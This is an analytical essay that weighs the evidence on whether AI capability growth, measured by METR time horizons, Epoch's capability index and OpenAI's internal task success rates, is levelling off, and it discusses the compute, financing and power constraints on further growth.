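The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. The exponential version of the base-and-reasoning model can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly if the reasoning term is close to zero, but it has more than eight times METR's error because the fit did not minimize error in minutes. Its low ranking is therefore weak evidence against exponential growth.

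Despite their headline result, Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say that the data alone cannot rule out either view. They present the S-curve as an alternative that deserves equal consideration. In his reply, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, treated the paper as an example of a wider habit of expecting growth curves to flatten soon.

### Base models and reasoning

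The paper's base-and-reasoning model also gives a cause for the slowdown. Until about 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text. With OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024, developers also began training models to work through a problem at length before answering. Ge and colleagues suggest that gains from the older method were already flattening when reasoning took over, and that gains from reasoning will flatten too.

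They write the horizon at time t as

h(t) = γ1 b(t) (1 + γ2 r(t))

Here b is the capability of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. For a model without reasoning, the bracket equals 1. In the version that fitted best, b and r are both logistic curves. The base curve inflects on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve inflects on 6 June 2026, almost seven months after the last model in the data.

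The data can hardly separate base capability from reasoning. The last model on the list without a reasoning mode is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month before the supposed inflection in base capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, can answer with or without extended reasoning, and the rest are reasoning models. Any later rise in horizons could come from better base models or better reasoning, and the fit divides the rise between them based on little more than the assumed shapes of the curves.

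Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about products of S-curves. Take k logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1 and a growth rate of 1, and space their inflections a distance α apart, where α is at least 2. Before the inflections begin, the product grows like exp(kx), where x is time. Between the first inflection and the last, it is roughly

exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

and after the last it stays between one quarter and 1. They take this as support for their account, in which overlapping technologies produce a long run of growth that looks exponential and then a plateau.

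On a logarithmic plot, however, the slope of the product falls throughout. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the slope of each logistic's logarithm falls from 1 to 0 as the logistic passes its inflection. The total slope therefore starts at k and falls by about 1 at each inflection. The logarithm of the middle formula also has a falling slope, k − x/α. The proportional growth rate of a product of a fixed set of S-curves can never rise, so the theorem cannot explain why doubling times became shorter after 2023.

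Ge and colleagues' fitted model differs because of the 1 in the bracket. While reasoning is poor, the bracket stays close to 1 and contributes almost no growth. It then rises quickly and levels off at 1 + γ2. The table compares proportional growth rates for the two forms in an invented example. The base curve has a rate of 1 and its inflection at time 0, the reasoning curve has a rate of 2 and its inflection at time 4, and γ2 is 9.

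| Time | Growth rate of b × r | Growth rate of b × (1 + 9r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 2.26 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2.08 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Growth in the right-hand column slows, speeds up as reasoning improves, then slows permanently. This pattern is much closer to METR's record than the pure product is. Growth from the bracket peaks ln(1 + γ2)/(2θ) before the reasoning curve's inflection, where θ is that curve's rate. In the example, the gap is about 0.6 time units. If Ge and colleagues were right about June 2026, the slowdown should therefore have shown on a logarithmic chart before then.

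### Four trends that fit equally well

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalyses METR's newer test results, which run up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. The post estimates ability and its trend together, whereas METR does so in two stages. It uses a Bayesian version of the models that examiners use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together. Like Nguyen and Fithian, it lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

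The author then modeled the growth of ability over time with a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so the straight line means the time horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic makes growth superexponential, the power law allows it to be faster or slower than exponential, and the saturating curve puts a ceiling on ability. All four were about equally accurate at predicting results left out of the fit. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

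Their forecasts differ widely. The table shows when each trend reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. The author links the 125-year horizon to the AI Futures forecasting model's milestone of fully automated coding.

| Trend in ability | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
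| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | | almost never | |

The month in this table seems to be a calendar month of about 730 hours, not METR's 167 working hours. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months and reaches one month in September 2028, it would have been about 3.6 hours in December 2025 using a 730-hour month, but only 50 minutes using a 167-hour month. METR measured a horizon far longer than 50 minutes. On METR's definition, the straight line would reach one month around the end of 2027.

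The choice of shape matters more than the uncertainty within any of these intervals, and the post's author leaves that choice to the reader's prior beliefs. The author learned nothing from fitting a more extreme shape, in which ability becomes infinite at some date, because the estimated date hardly moved from the one assumed at the start. The power-law fit did favour faster-than-exponential growth over slower-than-exponential growth. That doesn't exclude a ceiling, which a power law can't represent because its growth can slow but never stop.

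In the comments, a defender of METR's method pointed out that METR has data going back to GPT-2, and guessed that only a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. The author then added the older models and found that the scores of the four shapes still differed by only about three points. All four fit poorly around a kink in the data, near where the newer results begin. Two straight segments with different slopes might fit better, but none of the four shapes allows for that.

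Most of the discussion concerned a different claim, that METR overstates horizons at 80% success by about a factor of ten. The post distinguishes a task of average difficulty for its length from a task picked at random. Hard tasks lower the success rate on random picks more than easy ones raise it, so the 80% horizon is much shorter for random tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post gives 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for random ones, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

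The commenters answered that METR's curve already includes tasks of every difficulty at each length, so it describes random tasks more closely than average ones. The author conceded that the post had misdescribed METR's method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the post's figures were low because many task lengths are estimates. He recalled that where METR could check such estimates, only about 60% were within a factor of three of the measured human time. Treating estimates as measurements makes tasks of the same length seem to differ more in difficulty than they do.

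The two definitions agree at 50% success, so the dispute does not affect the main trend. Even at 80%, the choice of definition shifts the dates for a one-month horizon by only about a year or two.

### Horizons above the proposed ceiling

Before Ge and colleagues' preprint appeared, Anthropic had already released a model above the ceiling implied by their single S-curve. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR put its time horizon at about five hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which discusses Opus 4.5 on both METR's original tasks and an expanded set, was published on 29 January 2026, eleven days before the date on the preprint.

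When the refit includes Opus 4.5, a plain exponential matches the raw minutes about as well as any S-curve, and an S-curve with an inflection in June 2025 fits clearly worse. The apparent slowdown depended on a single measurement, and adding one more removed it. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was imprecise. The upper end of its confidence interval was 4.4 times the central estimate on the original tasks and 2.3 times on the expanded set.

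Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. The refitted S-curve gives 3.0 hours for that month, and the original exponential, extended from o1's 39 minutes at one doubling every 207 days, gives 2.7 hours. Both forecasts were too low by a factor of about four. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 100 days.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes the same surprise for a forecaster who had expected a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. A doubling time of seven months would have given a little under 20 hours. Opus 4.6 was already halfway to the 24-hour forecast with ten months of the year left.

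Lee explains that the interval around that figure, 5 to 66 hours, is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR too few failures to set an upper bound. But testing a ceiling of three and a half hours requires only a lower bound, and 5 hours is well above that ceiling.

METR then added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its task suite gives unreliable measurements above that length, so the figure shows that horizons grew past three or four hours, but not whether growth had sped up or slowed since February.

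The base-and-reasoning model allows more growth than the single S-curve, but its forecasts were also too low. Ge and colleagues report that it stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Doubling every 207 days from o1, the exponential would reach about four and a half hours by then, a level Opus 4.6 had already passed in February. The model's ceiling is also fairly low. On 6 June 2026, when the reasoning curve reaches its inflection, each component has less than one doubling left, so the ceiling is below four times that day's level, or about 16 hours. It is probably much lower, because the base curve passed its inflection eighteen months earlier.

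### Three sets of tasks

METR has changed its tasks twice, so a chart that combines results from before and after a change can show a bend caused by the new tasks. These are the doubling times METR has reported.

| Task set | Published | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1 | March 2025 | 207 days, for 2019–2025 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2026 | 131 days since 2023, 89 days since 2024 |
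| Time Horizon 2 | November 2026 | 3.6 months, or about 110 days |

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. It did not rerun any model from before 2023, so growth over the whole period cannot be compared directly with the original series. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set. Human testers had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. If those estimates are too high, recent horizons are also too high and the trend looks too steep.

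METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated. A month later, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reported that the horizons were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. METR had corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less, which makes the trend slightly less steep. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the recent pace, which is too small to make a ceiling of three and a half hours plausible.

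Kinniment and colleagues published the next update on 20 November 2026, using the Time Horizon 2 tasks. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months means that the time horizon grows roughly tenfold a year. That is about 110 days, between the 89 and 131 days in the row above, but the estimates use different tasks and a different span of models, so comparing them doesn't show whether growth has slowed or sped up since January. The result does count against a plateau in 2026, at least on tasks that a computer can check.

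*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes some of the weaker results. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The article relates this to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

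These results measure ability at only one date, and a growth curve needs several, so they cannot show whether judgement is improving slowly, quickly or not at all. A lower level of ability can go with the same rate of improvement, as it did on the messier tasks in the 2025 paper, although even those tasks were scored automatically.

### The claims that survive

METR's estimates for later models refute the claim that the horizon passed its inflection point in June 2025. At its steepest, the refitted curve rises by about two and a half hours a year, but METR's estimates rose by more than nine hours between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and Opus 4.6 in February. Even at the lower bound of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, the gain was over two hours in less than three months. These gains also refute Ge and colleagues' projection of a plateau in 2026.

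METR's seven-month doubling time also failed as a forecast because it was too slow. METR's critics could fairly point out that an exponential still fits only because METR and others re-estimated its rate. If the doubling time fell from 207 days to about 100, the trend is not a single exponential over the whole period. It could be two exponentials joined at a kink, or growth that is still speeding up.

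Ge and colleagues were right that METR's data could not exclude a ceiling, and the Bayesian reanalysis supports this. But they were wrong to treat a particular ceiling, close to the time horizon the best model had then reached, as well supported. A saturating curve with a ceiling of several hundred hours would be nearly indistinguishable from an exponential at 12 or 16 hours, and none of the later results counts against such a curve.

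Their claim that progress depends on new breakthroughs also stands, because it is conditional. If reasoning was a new technology with its own S-curve, growth will slow when that curve flattens unless something else sustains it. Kwa and colleagues similarly wrote that agent training might be a one-time boost. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* interprets the January figures as tenfold growth a year, but predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

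That expectation rests on simple arithmetic. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold while raising the total by 9%. Once reinforcement learning takes up half of the total, another tenfold increase requires five and a half times as much training compute overall. Growth in reinforcement learning compute then has to slow to roughly the pace of the total. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown yet, but it is a doubling time averaged over many models, so a slowdown would take a while to appear in it.

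## Whether other measures show slowing

If AI capability were close to a ceiling, progress should slow and stay slow on every measure without a maximum score, not just on METR's chart. One quarter without progress wouldn't be enough to show a ceiling, because new models are released at intervals.

The Epoch Capabilities Index suits this test because its scale has no maximum. The index rises about five points each time the time horizon doubles, so if the horizon grows exponentially, the index gains the same number of points each year. If the horizon instead follows a logistic curve, and the index gains 14 points a year while the horizon is far below its ceiling, the gain falls to 12.6 points a year when the horizon reaches a tenth of its ceiling, 10.5 at a quarter and 7 at half. A drop to 7 would be easy to notice, but a drop to 12.6 could be mistaken for noise, so a steady index is evidence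 only against a nearby ceiling.

### Epoch AI's comparison of curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. A straight line on any of these scales means steady progress, and on the logarithmic scale it means the time horizon is growing exponentially.

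Epoch fitted eight curves to each metric. One was a straight line, and another could change slope once, at a date fitted to the data. A third used one line for reasoning models and a separate line for all other models. The remaining five could bend only upwards, and ranged from a line with a slight logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date.

Epoch compared the curves by testing how well they predicted later models. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and checked the predictions against everything released afterward. It then added models to the fitting data one at a time, repeating the test after each addition. The main score was the typical error on models released within six months of the last one in the fit, a window Epoch chose in advance.

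Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch prepared the data in four ways. In one, it drew sloping lines between record-setting models to remove the effect of release dates. The main conclusions were the same with all four.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch also reran the comparison with individual data points left out to see whether the ranking of the curves would change. For any one metric, several upward-bending curves did about as well as the two lines, so the evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular form of speed-up.

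Whether the trend is two straight lines or an upward-bending curve matters for the S-curve question. Two straight lines mean that the pace rose once, in late 2024, and has been steady since, as one would expect if a new method had taken over from an older one. A curve that keeps bending upwards means that progress is still speeding up. If the two lines are right, a chart that starts in 2023 shows acceleration even though the pace has not changed since reasoning models arrived, and the newer method could still reach its limit.

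Epoch did not try any curve with a ceiling, so its study doesn't show how well S-curves fit compared with the others. But the line for reasoning models did not have to come out steeper. The two-line curve also benefits from hindsight, since nobody could have drawn a line through reasoning models in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released the first one. Epoch adds that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that happened within a few months. Developers also began to use more computing power when models answer questions, and more reinforcement learning in training.

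Progress on WeirdML V2 was steady and showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest change of pace.

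The three metrics that sped up mostly measure programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not show the same speed-up.

### The trend in 2026

Epoch puts the ECI trend at 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, time horizons double every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's. METR's November figure for the doubling time is 3.6 months.

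OpenAI's rate is 17% higher than Epoch's, but the two cover different models and periods, so the difference doesn't establish that growth sped up. The higher rate is still hard to reconcile with a slowdown, because most of OpenAI's period falls in 2026. If the horizon had reached half the ceiling of a logistic curve, the index should be gaining about 7 points a year.

Released models have stayed near the ECI trend. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Claude Mythos Preview, which caused alarm when METR added it to its chart in May 2026, was not far off that trend. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects very fast progress, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

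The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. This is slower than the doubling times METR reported for recent software tasks. But by May 2026 the institute's newer results lay above its earlier trend, whereas slowing towards a ceiling would have put them below it.

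### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that progress is still speeding up comes from models the public cannot use. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR staff examine its internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff surveys, and records of how much code its teams were writing. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. It published its findings on 5 November, and Mowshowitz quotes the report at length.

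METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of those models finished training between July and October.

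METR's overall judgement is more cautious than its confidence interval. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stresses that this share is very uncertain. If Anthropic is now improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate, an 80% share means that it would be improving them at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

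Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates. In informal polls on Slack, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since employees put little effort into them and individual productivity gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The 1.9 is the ratio of the recent growth rate to the earlier one, and METR says that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was a quarter higher than measured, the speed-up shrinks from 1.9 to 1.5. METR also warns that the AECI favours tasks with easily checked answers, which could make progress look more general than it is.

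*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text, however, also includes METR's reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the AECI had at times grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, which would increase the risks. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

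That judgement is more credible because METR's team, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial acceleration, and because METR criticised its host, saying that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration. But the finding covers only one company, and OpenAI's internal index shows no comparable sign of a doubled pace.

### The success rate that counts

Marcus's main objection to METR's chart is that a 50% success rate is a low standard. He thinks unreliability has always been the central weakness of generative AI, and that a system that fails half the time has not overcome it. Mythos came close to exhausting METR's tasks at 50%, but it would be well short of that if METR required 80% success, and further still at 95%. He adds that the tasks cover only software, and that real software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years.

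This is a strong objection to reading a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do any 16-hour task, but a weaker objection to the growth rate. Marcus himself says METR's 80% chart has the same general shape at a much lower level, and METR originally found about the same doubling time at both success rates. He is right that nobody has a comparable trend for 95% or 99% success, which is closer to what a company needs before it can stop checking the results.

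Marcus also credits much of the recent improvement to tools built around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers. Epoch's results are consistent with this, since the only metric without a speed-up was WeirdML, where models have no outside tools. Reinforcement learning would also explain this pattern, and the data do not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

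OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete the work its researchers give them. The estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rises from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rises from 13% to 35%.

These rates give a rough time horizon if we assume that a typical task takes 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges. METR's logistic formula has two unknowns, the horizon h and the slope β, so each month's two success rates are enough to solve for both.

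| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% and 80% horizons grew at very different rates because agents improved more on longer tasks. By October, their success rate fell more gradually as tasks got longer, which widened the gap between the two horizons. The 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's, while the 80% horizon grew very little.

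The 80% horizon is also less reliable than the 50% horizon, because it lies far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would hardly have changed, but the 80% horizon would have risen from 16 minutes to 28.

Success also varies widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but at 35% of tasks that involved launching training runs, 29% that involved building environments to train and test models, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Since even the best of these rates is just under 80%, an 80% horizon for the whole mixture of tasks has to be short, however well the agents do on the tasks that suit them.

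### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

Naam bases his case on the 80% horizon. He converts the models' ECI scores into METR time horizons and compares them with internal data from OpenAI and Google, which he takes from the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that forecasts an early leap to superhuman AI, are more than 110 times as long as either company's.

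Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is reasonably close to the 16 minutes obtained above from the company's two success rates. The gap is about four times larger when the companies' work is compared with the best available models instead of the same models.

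Naam argues that the gap is also widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. He does not blame the forecasters, who had no such data at the time, but he thinks they should now revise their projections.

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison. The 26.7-hour horizon was converted from index points, not measured directly. It is also longer than 16 hours, the length above which METR considered its earlier tasks unreliable. An error in the conversion could change the ratios a great deal but could hardly eliminate the gaps. Even if the conversion made the horizon ten times too long, the corrected figure would still be 13 times OpenAI's.

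Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's assessment suggests rapid progress at Anthropic, but it doesn't include the success rates on ordinary research tasks that would show whether the company is far ahead. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

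The objection that some of the tasks are impossible matters much more for an 80% horizon than for a 50% horizon. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in someone else's system, or to find an effect that does not exist. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks would not explain a low success rate on work that people routinely finish. Nobody can say how much of Naam's gap they account for without knowing how many there are.

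### How both sets of results could be right

Benchmark designers need self-contained problems that a computer can score. OpenAI's company records instead cover whatever its researchers hope an agent can do, and that changes as the agents improve. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise in its success rates may reflect changes in the tasks researchers delegate.

The bias can go either way. If agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and 70% of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 48%. If a better model then completes 80% of easy tasks and 35% of hard ones, but researchers respond by delegating harder work, so that only 30% of tasks are easy, the overall rate is 48.5%. The rate has barely changed, although the agents have improved on both kinds of task. The rate could also rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers stopped giving them hard tasks.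 Sorting tasks by length, as OpenAI does, removes only part of this bias.

AI may also be improving more slowly at work that is hard to check than at work that a program can score. METR's judgement tasks and Epoch's warning about its own metrics both suggest this. OpenAI's figures fit the pattern less well. Code is easier to test than a written summary, but according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded at only 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure between August and October, compared with 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks. Code that must fit into a large existing system may be harder than benchmark code, or OpenAI's estimates may be more lenient towards writing.

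Companies also publish figures on how much they use agents, but these are a poor measure of how fast the models are improving. OpenAI's agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day in October, up from half a day in May. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that delegating more tasks doesn't imply faster progress. He says AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but they release products only moderately faster and the benefit to users remains unclear.

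The dispute between Naam and the forecasters is partly about the level of ability and partly about its rate of growth. If horizons on real work were always one thirtieth as long as benchmark horizons, both would double equally often, and horizons on real work would reach any given length about five doublings later, a delay of a year and a half at METR's November rate. If the ratio between them is growing, horizons on real work are doubling less often, which pushes the dates back much further. For example, if benchmark horizons double every four months and horizons on real work every eight, the ratio doubles every eight months, although neither trend is slowing.

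Neither the benchmarks nor the company data show an S-curve. Progress on the open-ended indices has held steady or sped up, and the internal success rates rose between March and October. Slow growth in an 80% horizon could be the early part of a slow exponential, the upper part of an S-curve or the result of a changing mix of tasks, and two dates are too few to distinguish these. OpenAI could find out by giving each new model the same tasks that its researchers delegated in March. Success rates on those tasks would still level off near 100%, but the horizon calculated from them would show whether growth on real work was slowing.

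## What could limit AI capability, and when

None of these measures shows AI progress levelling off, but developers cannot keep increasing some inputs at the present rate for much longer. The most expensive input is computing power, or compute. Each year, developers train their largest models with about five times as much compute as the year before, at about three and a half times the cost.

If inputs grow more slowly, progress will probably slow too, but that would not put a ceiling on it. If each doubling of compute lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage, the horizon keeps growing as long as compute does, but takes longer to double if compute grows more slowly. A ceiling on capability is a stronger claim, because it means more compute, data and research no longer help beyond some level. As in the simulated epidemic, slower input growth and an approaching ceiling look alike on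 a chart while growth is still slowing.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Several of these growth rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the institute updated on 5 November 2026.

| Input | Recent growth | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5 times a year since 2020 | One source of growth should end around 2027 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year since 2024 | As long as spending grows about 70% a year |
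| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times a year since 2023 | No dated limit |
| Capital spending by five large cloud companies | 1.7 times a year | Beyond 2026 only with outside money |
| Electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres | 3 times a year, 2023–2025 | OpenAI's plans imply about 2.5 times a year to 2027 |
| Text for training | about 2.2 times a year, if it keeps pace with compute | Public text runs out between 2026 and 2032 |

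Training compute grows because developers use more chips, use better chips and train for longer. Run length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, according to Epoch AI, and should reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Runs longer than nine months make little economic sense, since a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year instead of 5. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

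The leading companies have also increased their compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025 at 15–20%. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute each year, while the world total tripled. If two companies start with 20% of the total and both growth rates continue, they'll have about 36% after two years and over 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world total.

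Growth in total computing power has slowed. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

According to Epoch's dashboard, growth in training compute, costs and power appears set to continue through 2030. Epoch's May newsletter on the laboratories' share of compute gives a reason for doubt. Once the leading companies can no longer take a larger share, quadrupling their compute each year would require the industry's capital spending to more than double each year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. According to the newsletter, this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Even with flat budgets, companies would still add chips, buy better ones and improve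 their methods, so the newsletter does not forecast a halt in progress.

### Who pays for the growth

Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. If it grew 70% a year, it would reach 10% in a little over four years, not counting the power stations and grid connections that the data centres need. Growth at this rate is therefore unlikely to last far into the 2030s unless AI makes the world much richer.

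The companies that build most of the data centres are already short of cash to build them. Epoch estimates that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder. Advisor Perspectives (2026), an investment site, says this had already happened by the second quarter. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026). Wall Street nevertheless raised its forecast of the industry's 2026 spending from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

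Companies can borrow the rest, at least for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt financing for Anthropic's data centres and chips, much of it committed before the company's revenue took off in 2026. Lenders provided $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees most of that debt, and Google provides a similar guarantee for the data centres. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on the part Broadcom guarantees and 8.5% on the part it doesn't, which is also repaid last.

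Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, but the guarantees come from suppliers that also profit from AI spending, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt the borrower and its guarantors at the same time. Broadcom and the lenders want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the rates of the first deals, that would cost roughly $700 billion to $900 billion.

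Repaying such sums depends on revenue. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. If it tripled every year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years. They use this calculation to show that revenue growth must slow within six years unless AI transforms the economy first, and don't regard it as a forecast. They suggest that the 2026 surge might be one S-curve in a stacked series, and that it began when coding agents became good enough for wide use. Even if the models stop improving, revenue will keep growing for a while as more customers adopt them, so it is a late and unreliable sign of a slowdown in capability.

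### Electricity, construction and data

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity will have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since the end of 2025. Another three years at that rate would bring it to almost 190 gigawatts, well over a third of the average electricity consumption of the United States. All the world's AI chips now draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the power used by New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

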